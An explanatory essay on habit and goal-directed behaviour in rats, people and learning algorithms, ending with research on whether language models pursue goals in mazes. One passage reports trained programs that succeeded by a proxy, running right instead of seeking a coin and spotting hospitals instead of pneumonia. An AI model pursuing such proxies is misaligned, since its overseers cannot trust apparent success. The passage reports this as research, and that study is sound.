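Even an accurate report of a person's reasons may not show how they chose. Some psychologists therefore use a version of the value test instead of relying on reports. They change what an action leads to and watch whether the person keeps doing it. Psychologists first developed these tests with rats, which can't report their reasons, and later adapted them for people.

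### Making the reward worthless

Adams and Dickinson introduced the outcome devaluation test in 1981, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. It has three steps:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenter makes the pellets worthless to the rat. One way is to let it eat until it is full. Another is to inject it with lithium chloride after it eats the pellets, which makes it ill and puts it off them.
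3. The rat goes back to the lever, which no longer delivers anything, and the experimenter counts its presses.

The experimenter compares these presses with those of rats that still want the pellets. After moderate training, rats press less for pellets they no longer want, but after extensive training they keep pressing. Psychologists conclude that the surroundings then trigger the pressing directly, whether or not the rat wants the food.

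The last step has to be free of rewards. If the lever still delivered pellets, even a rat pressing out of habit would gradually learn to press less, because each press would bring a nasty pellet. Without pellets, a rat can press less from the start only if it knows that pressing produces pellets and takes into account that it no longer wants them. But all rats eventually stop pressing a lever that does nothing. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues warn in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not* that experimenters who count presses for too long may find no difference between the groups and mistake this for a habit.

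The way rats earn their food also affects how soon they form habits. Suppose a rat that presses 20 times a minute doubles its speed. On a ratio schedule, where every twentieth press earns a pellet, it now gets two pellets a minute instead of one. On an interval schedule, where a pellet becomes available about once a minute and the next press collects it, the rat still gets about one. Rats on interval schedules form habits sooner, perhaps because they experience little connection between how much they press and how much they eat. Both schedules leave most presses unrewarded, which experimenters need because animals used to a pellet for every press soon give up when the pellets stop. The rat experiments therefore rarely cover habits like the commuter's, since she saves ten minutes every time she takes the bridge.

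The animal results are not entirely consistent, either. López, Soto and Bura (2016) cite a 2002 study as evidence against the effect of long training. Watson and colleagues also report that habits do not emerge when rats learn two actions that earn different rewards. That finding makes it harder to apply the results to choices between options, although the commuter has practised only one of her two roads.

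### Breaking the link between action and reward

In the other standard test, contingency degradation, the reward is as good as ever but the action no longer helps to get it. The experimenter starts to give rewards when the animal has not acted. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, measure the link like this:

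Δ*P* = probability of a reward after acting − probability of a reward after not acting

If pressing a key brings a reward 60 per cent of the time and waiting never does, Δ*P* is 0.6 − 0, or 0.6. If waiting instead brings a reward 90 per cent of the time, Δ*P* is 0.6 − 0.9, or −0.3, so anyone who wants rewards should stop pressing, and someone who keeps pressing out of habit will get fewer rewards.

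The two tests may not be interchangeable, although researchers have often treated them that way. Molinero and colleagues cite studies in which rats with damage in or around the hippocampus no longer responded to contingency degradation but still responded to devaluation.

### Longer training in people

In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that long training has the same effect on people as on rats. Their 31 participants pressed keys in a brain scanner to earn M&Ms and corn chips on an interval schedule, for one day or three. They then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Afterwards, people with one day of training pressed less for that snack, but people with three days kept pressing for it.

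de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe five attempts to produce habits by longer training, with 304 people in all.

| What the researchers made worthless | People | Shorter training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a shock to one wrist | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal |
| Avoiding a loud noise in one ear | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal |
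| Coins of certain kinds | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal |
| M&Ms or corn chips | 64 | 1 day | 3 days |
| M&Ms or popcorn | 51 | 1 day | 3 days |

All five failed. In the shock experiment, the researchers disconnected the electrodes from one wrist, and people's responses to the signal for that wrist fell by 74 percentage points on average, while their responses to the other signal fell by only two. Longer training did not reliably change this. In the noise experiment, people with 48 trials seemed slightly less sensitive than people with four, but people with 96 did not, which is hard to explain if repetition builds habits.

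The last two experiments copied Tricomi's closely, but without the scanner. In the corn chip experiment, people in the three-day group pressed the keys 8,642 times on average, compared with 1,897 times in the one-day group. Both groups pressed less for the snack they had just filled up on, and the Bayes factor was about 4 in favour of no effect of training. Each experiment had roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect half the size of Tricomi's, so smaller effects could have gone undetected. People still pressed somewhat for snacks they no longer wanted, which could have been habit, but longer training did not increase this pressing.

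Pool, Gera and colleagues (2022), a team that included Tricomi, then repeated her experiment in four laboratories, with 306 people in five samples. *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression* found no reliable effect of longer training in any sample. After eating their fill of one snack, 94 people clearly changed how they pressed and 212 hardly did. Those 212 made up 68 per cent of the people trained for one day and 71 per cent of those trained for three. Pool and colleagues suggest that a single day may already have made most people's pressing habitual, which would leave little for further training to add.

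Pool and colleagues also looked at stress in the 199 people who had completed questionnaires. Among people who reported little anxiety, worry and isolation, longer training did make behaviour less sensitive to the value of the snack. It had no such effect among people who reported a lot, who seemed insensitive even after short training. They think this difference could explain why Tricomi found an effect when others did not, because anxious people may be less willing to lie in a scanner.

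This ingenious explanation rests on an exploratory analysis, and later results count against it. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, describe another repetition of Tricomi's experiment, this time in a scanner, which still found no effect of training. They also looked for the effect of stress in their own sample of 105 people and did not find it, although their questionnaires grouped the symptoms somewhat differently.

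### Goals that look like habits

Someone who has just eaten a bowl of M&Ms may keep earning more because she wants to take them home, is bored, or thinks the experimenter wants her to keep pressing. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that many of the people who seemed to be acting out of habit in these experiments were pursuing such goals.

To test this, they replaced the snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold bars of equal monetary value. After one or three days of training, they announced that one of the two would now cost people money. Of 107 students, 71 (66 per cent) clearly adjusted their pressing, compared with 31 per cent in Pool's study. If anything, longer training seemed to make people more sensitive, since 77 per cent of the three-day group clearly adjusted, compared with 56 per cent of the one-day group. Most of the remaining students adjusted a little. Some of them never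 pressed for the devalued outcome during the test, but had pressed so rarely in training that their behaviour hardly changed.

People who kept pressing also tended to rate the supposedly worthless outcome more highly. The correlation between how well devaluation had worked on a person and how much their behaviour changed was 0.32 in the new experiment and 0.20 in Pool's data. So failed devaluation probably explains some of the apparent habits, but it leaves most of the differences between Pool's participants unexplained. An announcement about losing money is also more noticeable than a full stomach, and may prompt people to think about what they are doing.

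Molinero and colleagues had a similar problem with contingency degradation. In three preregistered experiments, with 50, 57 and 147 people, participants earned coins by pressing a key when they saw a shape. Over three days, they practised with one shape four times as much as with another. The researchers then changed Δ*P* from 0.6 to −0.3, so that pressing made coins less likely. In the largest experiment, people had been pressing in 91 per cent of the one-second periods for both shapes. This fell to 40 per cent for the more practised shape and 38 per cent for the other. People who kept pressing tended to believe that it still earned coins, and those who believed this were acting on a mistaken belief rather than out of habit.

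Molinero and colleagues conclude that the test fails to detect habits, not that three days of practice produce none. Some other experiments have found habits after similar training, so this conclusion is more than a convenient way to explain away a negative result.

### Catching habits before people correct them

In 2019, Hardwick and colleagues taught people which keys went with four symbols and then swapped two of the keys. People who had practised for four days pressed the old keys more often than people who had practised for one session, but only when they had to respond within about 300 to 600 milliseconds. Given more time, they pressed the correct keys. This suggests that practice had strengthened the old response, and that people in slower experiments suppress it before they act.

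Most everyday actions allow more than half a second, so Oh and Collins (2025), in *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, tried to get people to relax their control without rushing them. Participants pressed keys to move an orange figure through a cross-shaped maze, either 200 or 600 times. They then learned that two of the keys were swapped for a blue figure. In the final test, the two colours came in random order and were visible only at the start of each trial, so people had to remember which one they had seen. At the end of each trial, they had three seconds to press as many keys as they liked, which let them correct themselves.

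Oh and Collins counted a slip whenever someone pressed the key that was right for the other colour. They combined the slips into an index:

habit index = (blue slips − ½ × blue random errors) − (orange slips − ½ × orange random errors)

Subtracting half of the random errors allows for slips that people make by pressing a wrong key at random. If someone slips 20 per cent of the time with blue and 8 per cent with orange, and makes random errors 4 per cent of the time with each, her index is (20 − 2) − (8 − 2), or 12 percentage points. A high index means that the older, orange responses dominate.

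In the main version of the experiment, with 44 people in the shorter-training group and 48 in the longer one, the index was higher after longer training for presses made about 0.5 to 1.5 seconds into the response period. The difference had largely gone by the end. A conference paper, *Computational insights from a novel habit induction protocol*, reports the same pattern in groups of 37 and 36, and also gives results for each part of the index. People with longer training made reliably fewer slips with the orange figure, but the increase in their slips with the blue one was not reliable on its own. The clearest effect of practice was therefore that people kept to the old behaviour more consistently where it was still correct. The researchers excluded about half of the participants, for reasons such as inattention or pressing keys indiscriminately.

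Laboratory training may be too short. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, which reports more success, points out that everyday habits take weeks or months of spaced practice to form. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic problem in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*. They gave the same people six tasks meant to measure habits and found no sign that the tasks measured the same thing, or that the scores matched the habits people reported in daily life. They did find that choosing an option more often in training made people more habitual later, even in a task without rewards.

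### Whether a goal drives every habit

A professor heads for the door he has used for years, although he knows it is closed for renovation. The psychologists Kruglanski and Szumowska (2020), who gave this example, hold that goals drive all human action. On their view, a leftover goal of using the old entrance overrides his goal of using the new one. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021), in *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, reply that the familiar path triggers his usual response directly, and that his goals take over when he reaches the barrier. They see habits and goals as separate systems that interact. The habit of fastening a seat belt, for example, keeps people safe even if they aren't pursuing safety each time they reach for the belt.

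If habits and the pursuit of goals depend on separate systems, a change of surroundings should disrupt a habit without affecting the pursuit of goals. Stress, tiredness and hurry should disrupt the pursuit of goals but leave habits intact. If goals drive habits, a habit should stop when its goal no longer matters to the person, and she should readily switch when she finds a better way to reach the goal.

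In 2011, Neal and colleagues gave people fresh or stale popcorn. In a cinema, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn there ate the stale popcorn even though they said they disliked it, while people with weaker habits ate more if it was fresh. In a meeting room where people watched music videos, both groups ate more if the popcorn was fresh. Changing the room seems to have removed the cue for the habit, as Wood and colleagues would predict.

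The psychologist Jan De Houwer suggested that regular popcorn eaters might value eating popcorn as part of going to the cinema. Wood and colleagues answer that such people would then have reported liking the stale popcorn more. This answer isn't convincing, because someone can enjoy a ritual without enjoying the food. Their broader objection is better. They argue that whenever researchers rule out one goal, a defender of the goal view can propose another, so no experiment could show that a habit has no goal behind it. De Houwer has acknowledged this difficulty.

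But researchers can still test for particular goals. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues believe that habits are separate from goal-directed actions, yet they explained Pool's results much as De Houwer might, by looking for goals that the experimenters had overlooked. Some of the evidence for separate habits is also weak. Wood and colleagues cite an experiment in which frequent runners recognised words like "jogging" faster after subliminal exposure to the places where they ran, but not after exposure to their goals for running. Other priming experiments have fared badly, so it would be unwise to rely on this one.

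The best evidence for separate systems comes from rats. Watson and colleagues describe experiments in which disabling the inner part of the dorsal striatum, a region deep in the brain, made lever pressing habitual. Disabling the outer part made habitual pressing sensitive to the reward's value again. Human brains probably have something similar, but these experiments don't show how often people's habits run without a goal.

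A goal might also start a habit without guiding every step. Watson and colleagues think this could explain slips like that of the cyclist who turned towards work, where a goal starts the journey and a familiar routine then takes over. Oh and Collins similarly suggest that habits are well-practised sets of responses that people use to pursue a goal. If so, the commuter's goal of getting to work may start her drive each morning, but she may no longer evaluate the turn towards the bridge.

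### A devaluation test for the commuter

The commuter seems to fail the value test of choice if she hears on the radio before leaving home that roadworks have slowed traffic on the bridge, but takes it anyway. But an observer would first have to check that she understood the report, still wanted to save time and had no other reason to take the bridge, such as the view. Without those checks, the observer could make the mistake that Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found in the snack experiments.

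The timing of her switch matters for the same reason that rats do the final test without pellets. If she takes the town centre route that very morning, she must be using what she knows about where each road leads. If she switches only after a week of queues, the delays may just have weakened the habit.

Most people in the laboratory experiments would probably switch at once, since their behaviour usually changed with the value of its outcome, even after thousands of repetitions. The clearest failures were hurried presses that people could correct a second later. Habits may well override goals more often outside the laboratory, where people are thinking about other things, as the popcorn eaters and the professor suggest. But these experiments give no reason to think that most everyday habits persist regardless of their outcomes.

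Even if the commuter switches to the town centre at once, this doesn't show that she was choosing the bridge on earlier mornings. She may have taken it for years without comparing the two roads, until today's radio report made her choose between them.

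## Habit and planning as learning algorithms, in animals and machines

The commuter could take the bridge for years without comparing the two roads if her brain had stored how well each road usually turned out. Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies learning from rewards, gives exact accounts of how this might work. Programs that learn this way can play Atari video games at a human level, and psychologists use the same algorithms to model habits and planning in rats and people. An algorithm is also easier to examine than a person, because anyone can inspect it to see whether the present value of an outcome affected what it did.

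### Stored values and calculated values

Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018), in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, describe two ways to estimate what an action is worth. A model-free learner stores one number for each action and corrects it after each result:

new value = old value + learning rate × prediction error

In the simplest case, the prediction error is the reward just received minus the action's stored value. The learning rate, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far a single result moves that stored value. The learner records only how good the action was, not what it led to.

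A model-based learner, or planner, stores what each action leads to and what each outcome is worth. When it has to act, it adds up the possible outcomes:

value of an action = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome × its present value)

Suppose a rat has two levers. Lever L always delivers a food worth 1 to the rat, and lever R a different food worth 0.8. After enough practice, a learner of either kind values L at 1 and R at 0.8, and presses L. Then, away from the levers, L's food makes the rat ill and becomes worthless to it, as in a devaluation experiment.

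A planner now values L at 1 × 0, or 0, and R at 1 × 0.8, or 0.8. It switches to R without pressing L again. The model-free learner still has a value of 1 stored for L because it hasn't pressed L since the food changed. If it presses L and gets the food, now worth 0, the prediction error is 0 − 1, or −1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value of L falls to 0.9, which is still higher than R's 0.8.

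| Presses of L since its food became worthless | Stored value of L | Stored value of R | Model-free learner's next press | Planner's next press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | L | R |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | L | – |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.8 | L | – |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.8 | R | – |

The model-free learner switches after three unrewarded presses. With a learning rate of 0.01, it would need 23. It does respond to value, but only to value it has experienced by pressing the lever, so whether it passes the value test of choice depends on how long the observer waits.

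The update rule doesn't explain why long training makes rats less sensitive to devaluation. Once the stored value of L reaches 1, another thousand presses leave it at 1, and three bad results are still enough to change the rat's preference. Theorists therefore also try to explain what determines which system is in control. Nathaniel Daw and colleagues proposed in 2005 that the brain relies on whichever system's estimate is less uncertain, so stored values take over as practice makes them more accurate. Kool and colleagues object that this can't explain why people plan more when more money is at stake. They think the brain compares the extra reward from planning with the effort it takes.

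### Signs of both in people

Daw and colleagues also designed the best-known test of which method people use. In one version, players choose between two spaceships. Each ship flies to its own planet 70 per cent of the time and to the other ship's planet 30 per cent of the time. On the planet, players pick one of two aliens, who may give them treasure.

The rare flights help distinguish the two kinds of learning. Suppose you pick the first ship, land on the planet the second ship usually flies to, and win. A model-free learner becomes more likely to pick the first ship again, because a win followed that choice. A planner becomes more likely to pick the second ship, because it usually goes to the planet with the treasure. Kool and colleagues report that people's choices show a mixture of the two patterns. When people also had to keep numbers in mind, the signs of planning almost disappeared.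 Something similar may happen to the commuter as she rehearses a meeting while driving.

The reverse inference, from a failed devaluation test to a model-free learner, is harder. Garrett and colleagues (2023) showed that a learner that only plans can also ignore devaluation if it groups its experiences by circumstance. A rat that fell ill in its home cage might conclude that the food is bad there but still good beside the lever. It would then press L because it was planning from a mistaken belief, much like the people who kept pressing keys because they thought this still earned coins.

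### Habits that store no values

Most researchers in this field treat habits as model-free learning. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, think this is a mistake. On older theories, a habit grows stronger whenever someone repeats an action, whether or not the action pays. There is also a problem with the brain evidence. Habits and goal-directed behaviour depend on different regions, but model-free and model-based learning seem to use largely the same ones, and mostly those that goal-directed behaviour depends on. Miller and colleagues therefore assign both kinds of value learning to the goal-directed system, and give habits a rule of their own:

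new habit strength = old habit strength + learning rate × (action − old habit strength)

Here "action" is 1 if the learner has just done the thing and 0 if it has done something else. Reward doesn't appear in the rule. *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* applies the rule to doctors who dismiss computer warnings. The habit's strength is 0 before the warnings are introduced and rises each time a doctor dismisses one.

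If the habit strength for L starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1, 22 presses of L raise it to about 0.9. After the food becomes worthless, three more presses raise it further, to 0.91, 0.919 and 0.927, whereas the same three presses lowered the model-free value to 0.729. The habit alone would keep the rat pressing L for ever. It weakens only if the goal-directed system gets the rat to press R instead. If the habit strengths are 0.9 for L and 0 for R, seven presses of R in a row would make R the stronger habit.

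Miller and colleagues simulated a learner with a goal-directed system and a habit system. For 1,000 trials, one action earned a reward half the time and the other never did, and then the reward probabilities swapped. The goal-directed system soon favoured the second action. The habit system continued to favour the first until the learner had chosen the second consistently for some time. *Habits without values* (2019) shows that the model also reproduces rats' insensitivity to devaluation and contingency degradation, and the tendency of people and animals to repeat their last choice regardless of its result.

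A model that reproduces findings its designers already knew about hasn't passed a very hard test. Repetition without reward is a better test, because only the value-free account predicts that it will build a habit, and Nebe and colleagues found that it did. These habits had little to do with the kind that devaluation tests measure. The value-free rule also requires a brain signal for the difference between what an animal did and how strongly it was already disposed to do it. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* reports that some dopamine neurons provide this signal, separately from the better-known dopamine signal for unexpected reward. It's quite possible that both accounts are right, about different parts of what people call habit.

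### What the commuter's habit has stored

If the commuter's habit is model-free, it summarises how well her past drives over the bridge turned out. If the bridge had been slow in her first few months, she would not have acquired the habit. During roadworks, each slow crossing slightly lowers the stored value of the bridge route, and she switches when it drops below the value of the town centre route.

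On Miller and colleagues' account, the habit depends only on how often she has taken the bridge. She would have acquired the same habit if a diversion had forced her over it every morning for a year, even if she had been late every time. Slow crossings don't weaken the habit, so to change it she would have to deliberately drive through the town centre, probably more than once.

A model-free habit would still select a road by its value, although that value may be out of date. A value-free habit doesn't evaluate anything. It preserves her forgotten decision only because that decision led her to take the bridge, and it would equally preserve a route she had started taking by accident.

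She originally weighed ten minutes against a toll, but neither habit contains that comparison. A model-free learner would combine the time and the toll in a single number. If she lost half her income, the toll should matter more, but the stored number would stay the same until she had paid the toll a few times and minded the expense. A planner that kept time and money separate could account for her lower income before she left the house.

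### Selecting a goal by habit

A planner has far too many possible goals to evaluate them all. Kool and colleagues give the example of a journalist who covers a different story each day. Getting interviews was a good goal yesterday and will be again today, so she can select it from a store of goals that have worked before. But she still has to plan how to get each interview, because getting one with a president is very different from getting one with a dissident.

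Cushman and Morris (2015), in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans*, tested whether people do this, using a modified version of the spaceship task. Kool and colleagues describe the design:

1. On each trial, the participant chose between two actions from a set of four. Actions 1 and 3 usually led to a blue state, and the other two usually led to a red one.
2. Occasionally, and equally often for every action, the participant landed in a green state instead and won or lost there.
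3. On a later trial, the experimenters looked at whether that result affected the choice of a different action with the same usual destination.

For example, someone chooses action 1, presumably to reach blue, but lands in green and wins. The win would not affect a planner's next choice, since all four actions are equally likely to lead to green. A model-free learner that stores values only for actions would become more likely to choose action 1 but not action 3. In several experiments, participants became more likely to choose action 3. The reward seems to have strengthened their goal of reaching blue, and they then used what they knew about the actions to find another way to reach it.

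This is better evidence of automatic goal selection than the priming studies, because a precise model predicts both the effect and the trials where it should appear. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* reports a similar effect of rare rewards on people's first choices, though that result concerns actions, not goals. However, the goal-selection study doesn't show that people are unaware of the goal they select. A participant might decide that aiming for blue had been lucky and do it again, which would be poor reasoning but still a conscious choice.

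Ballard, Waskom and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Reinforcement Creates Enduring Facilitation of Goal-directed Behavior*, looked for other signs that goals can become habits. On each trial, a cue told the 86 participants whether to judge moving coloured shapes by colour, shape or direction. Correct answers earned money 85 per cent of the time under one rule and 15 per cent under the other two. When the payments stopped, people remained slightly more accurate and about 1.7 per cent faster with the rule that had paid well. If using that rule had become a habit, they should also have been worse at switching away from it, but the study found no reliable sign of this. Because the cue decided which rule to apply, the experiment measured how well people pursued a goal they had been given, not which goal they would select.

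### Butlin's minimal agents

Computer scientists call any program that learns from rewards an "agent", and the philosopher Patrick Butlin thinks they are right to. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) contrasts these programs with ones trained by supervised learning, such as the image classifier AlexNet. During training, AlexNet labels a picture, receives the correct label and adjusts itself. Its answer has no effect on which picture comes next, whereas a program that learns from rewards affects what it will face next, and can learn to do something unrewarding now because it leads to a reward later.

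For Butlin, an agent's behaviour must come from a learning process that picks up on such connections and tends to increase reward over a whole series of steps. To see how a model-free learner can do this, suppose that pressing L now delivers no food but opens a door to a second room, where pulling a chain delivers food worth 1. The prediction error needs an extra term:

prediction error = reward + discount × value of the best next action − old value

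The discount makes later rewards count for less, but it can be 1 here. With a learning rate of 0.1 and all values starting at 0, the first visit raises the value of the chain to 0.1 and leaves L at 0. On the second visit, L rises to 0.01, because it leads to the chain, which now has value, and the chain rises to 0.19. On the third, L reaches 0.028. The value of the food gradually passes back to the lever, and the learner comes to press L because of what it can do next.

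The original two-lever task doesn't meet Butlin's standard, because pressing a lever leaves the learner facing the same two levers, with no later situation to work towards. Butlin says that systems built for such tasks are not generally agents. A planner whose programmer supplied its model of the world isn't an agent either, because it has learned nothing. A door and a chain seem a small difference on which to base agency, although any account of minimal agency has to draw a line somewhere. Seeing a program switch levers at the right moment is therefore not enough to show that it is an agent in Butlin's sense.

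Agents in this sense have goals, but Butlin warns that he does not mean goals held in mind, or goal-directed behaviour as opposed to habit. The model-free learner in the two rooms has the goal of getting reward because of how it learned, without representing any outcome. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) sets a higher standard, requiring an agent to be able to model what would happen if it acted differently. Only the planner can do this. Since Butlin is looking for the least that agency requires, the disagreement is partly about what the word "agent" means.

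Butlin (2023) makes a stronger claim about planners in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, arguing that learners which use a model to search ahead are capable of something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons. The lever example supports this. Davidson's account requires a want and a belief, and the planner has counterparts of both in the food's present value and the probability that the lever delivers it. If either changes, the planner may press the other lever. The model-free learner has merged the two into one stored number, so it has no separate value for the food to update when it learns that the food is worthless. It is unclear whether a counterpart of a want is enough, since nobody has established that such a program is aware of wanting anything.

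### Intent without a model

Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, argue that even model-free learners can intend outcomes. They are partly concerned that some laws would be impossible to enforce against algorithms without intentions, because offences such as deception depend on what the offender intended. This concern is a good reason to want a test of intent, but it doesn't show that algorithms have intentions.

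Their main argument starts from three conditions that the legal philosopher R. A. Duff set for intending an outcome. The agent wants the outcome, believes that the action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a reward for the outcome can stand in for wanting it. They suggest that training can stand in for the other two conditions if it made the learner choose the action more often because the action tended to produce the outcome. They admit that this may stretch "belief" too far. It does seem to, because in the lever example nothing in the model-free learner connects L with food rather than with anything else worth 1.

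Ashton and Franklin also consider Duff's test of failure, under which people intend an effect if they would regard their action as having failed without it. For a learner with stored values, they propose looking for something like disappointment. The first three presses of L after devaluation produce prediction errors of −1, −0.9 and −0.81, so the learner registers that things have gone worse than expected. But if the experimenter had replaced the food with water that was also worth 1, there would have been no error. At most, then, the learner intended to get reward, not food. Courts usually need to know whether someone intended a specific outcome, such as another person believing a lie.

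The value-free habit fails even this test, because its only error signal depends on what the learner did, not on the result. A program that no longer compares its results with stored values also fails. Many programs stop learning before people use them, and after that they only look up what to do. Ashton and Franklin accept that it may make sense to call a model-free learner intentional only in combination with the environment that trained it.

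They get some support from Schlosser's view that habitual actions can be intentional, but Schlosser requires a conscious intention somewhere in the habit's past. A program that began by pressing levers at random has no such intention in its past, unless someone can show that it was conscious while it learned.

### Compressing a planner into a table

One objection to drawing any firm line between planning and stored responses is that anyone who knows what a planner would do in every situation can write the answers in a table, or train a second program to copy them. The copy will behave exactly like the planner. In the lever example, the table needs only two rows: press L if L's food is good, and press R if it is worthless. The copy switches as promptly as the planner did and passes the devaluation test without calculating anything.

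Butlin replies that the copy isn't an agent, because agency depends on history. The copy learned which answers to give, but only the system that first worked them out learned from the connection between those answers and later rewards. By the same reasoning, a reward learner that has stopped learning is still an agent. The reply is consistent, but it means that two programs with identical workings can differ in whether they are agents.

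Butlin's reply also raises a problem for value-free habits. Miller and colleagues hold that a habit learns by copying what the person does, much as the second program copies the planner. If copying rules out agency, the commuter's turn towards the bridge would not be an action when habit alone produces it. Butlin could answer that the commuter is a single system whose goal-directed learning also helped to produce the turn. That seems right for the commuter, but it's less clear why a planner and its copy shouldn't count as a single system too.

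The objection is weaker in practice, because the table must already contain a response for every situation. With 20 levers that each deliver a different food, and each food either good or worthless, it would need 2²⁰ rows, or more than a million. A planner needs only the current value of each food and a list of which lever delivers which food. If someone adds a lever, the planner can use it once it learns what the lever delivers, but the table has no row for it. An observer can therefore often tell the two apart by making a change that the table doesn't cover.

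Brains may compress plans in a similar way. Kool and colleagues describe an experiment by Samuel Gershman and colleagues in which people first learned that one action was better than another, and later, in a separate phase, that it led to the worse of two places. They then became less keen on the action, although they had not taken it in the meantime and knew that only the first step now earned money. A short rest beforehand made the change larger. Kool and colleagues think people use idle moments to run through what they know and update their stored values. If so, the commuter could hear about the roadworks in the evening, picture the queue, and turn towards the town centre the next morning without thinking about it.

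## Tests of whether language models pursue goals

A planner and a lookup table copied from its actions can press the same levers at the same moments, so an observer who only counts successes can't tell which one is planning. The same problem arises on a larger scale with language models, which can carry out long tasks such as writing and testing a program. A fixed routine that happened to suit the task would finish it too, so success isn't enough to show that a model is pursuing the goal of finishing, though people naturally describe it that way.

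### Success without the goal

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, mention a program that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right. As long as the coin was at the right-hand end of the level, running right collected it every time, so nobody could tell from the scores that the program wasn't heading for the coin. They also mention a program that seemed to diagnose pneumonia from X-rays but had learned to recognise which hospital took the picture.

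Failure isn't good evidence either, because a system may pursue a goal and miss it if it lacks the skill or is wrong about its surroundings, like the people who kept pressing a key because they thought it still earned coins. Asking a language model what its goal is doesn't help much, since models' reports of how they weigh different factors in their choices are only moderately accurate. Researchers have therefore tried changing the situation, looking inside the model, and changing what it has learned about its own rewards.

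### A model in a maze

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined the first two approaches in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, find its way to a goal square in a maze. The model saw the whole maze as text, one symbol per square, and moved one step at a time. The 300 mazes ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floors to dense walls, and the model attempted each one ten times.

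In the smallest mazes, 97.3 per cent of the model's moves lay on a shortest path to the goal, compared with 78.7 per cent in the largest. The researchers also rotated the mazes, reflected them, or swapped the start and the goal, which changes the correct moves but not the difficulty. None of these changes reliably affected the model's performance. A fixed routine such as always running right would have failed, so this is reasonable evidence that the position of the goal affected the moves.

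The results with keys were harder to interpret. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every attempt. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of attempts, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another maze, two paths were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model collected the key 67.3 per cent of the time and reached the goal 71.4 per cent of the time, compared with 75.5 per cent in the same maze without a key.

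Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned from its training text that keys bring progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with the goal in its instructions. If so, the detours resemble the bus driver stopping his own car at a bus stop. Going to a key usually helps in a game, and the model sometimes does it even when the key is no use.

### Comparing the moves with the model's own map

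To find out what information the model had about the maze, Arghal and colleagues recorded its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They trained a probe, a small separate program, to guess from these numbers what each square contained. The probe was right about 70 per cent of the time. It nearly always identified the goal square, but it also marked several neighbouring squares as the goal. Its single best guess was on average less than two steps from the goal, even in the largest mazes. It was worse at finding walls. The activations therefore seem to contain an approximate map of the maze.

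A second kind of probe was used to predict the model's upcoming moves. Before the model wrote out its reasoning, the best probe got the next move right 41.5 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. After the reasoning, accuracy rose to 66.5 per cent, while the map became harder to read. Longer plans were harder to detect. Before the reasoning, the probe got all of the next five moves right in only 7.3 per cent of cases, although guessing would succeed in only about 0.1 per cent (0.25⁵).

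The researchers then worked out the shortest path on each decoded map and compared it with what the model did.

| Maze size | Moves that were right in the real maze | Moves that were right on the decoded map | Wrong moves that were right on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
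| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

Averaged over all the mazes, about 58 per cent of the model's mistakes would have been correct if the decoded map had been accurate (last column). Arghal and colleagues infer that many failures came from a poor picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

That reading is sensible, but the evidence for it is not strong. There are only four possible moves, and often two of them lead closer to a given square, so a mistaken move will often fit a slightly mistaken map by chance. The real maze also predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did at every size, which is odd if the model was following the map. The researchers think this happened because they picked a single square for the goal when the map was blurred. When they allowed several candidate squares, the maps fitted the moves better than the real maze did. But allowing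 more candidates makes more moves count as right, so some improvement was inevitable.

A probe also shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. When the researchers altered the activations directly, the model's choice of moves changed only if they altered every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Altering a single layer at the points where the probes had read the map had no effect. Arghal and colleagues accept that they have not yet shown that the map causes the moves.

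### Whether the goal is in the eye of the beholder

In an earlier paper, *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) deny that any such study could establish a system's goal as a matter of fact. They criticise a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, under which a system is more directed towards a goal the better its behaviour can be predicted by assuming it pursues that goal. The standard illustration is a mouse that keeps moving towards cheese.

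If there is no cheese in the maze, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse wandering at random does as well as one searching for it. The same is true if the cheese is replaced with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. Rajcic and Søgaard regard such cases as technical problems that better definitions might fix. MacDermott and colleagues already hold that nothing can be directed towards an outcome it can't affect.

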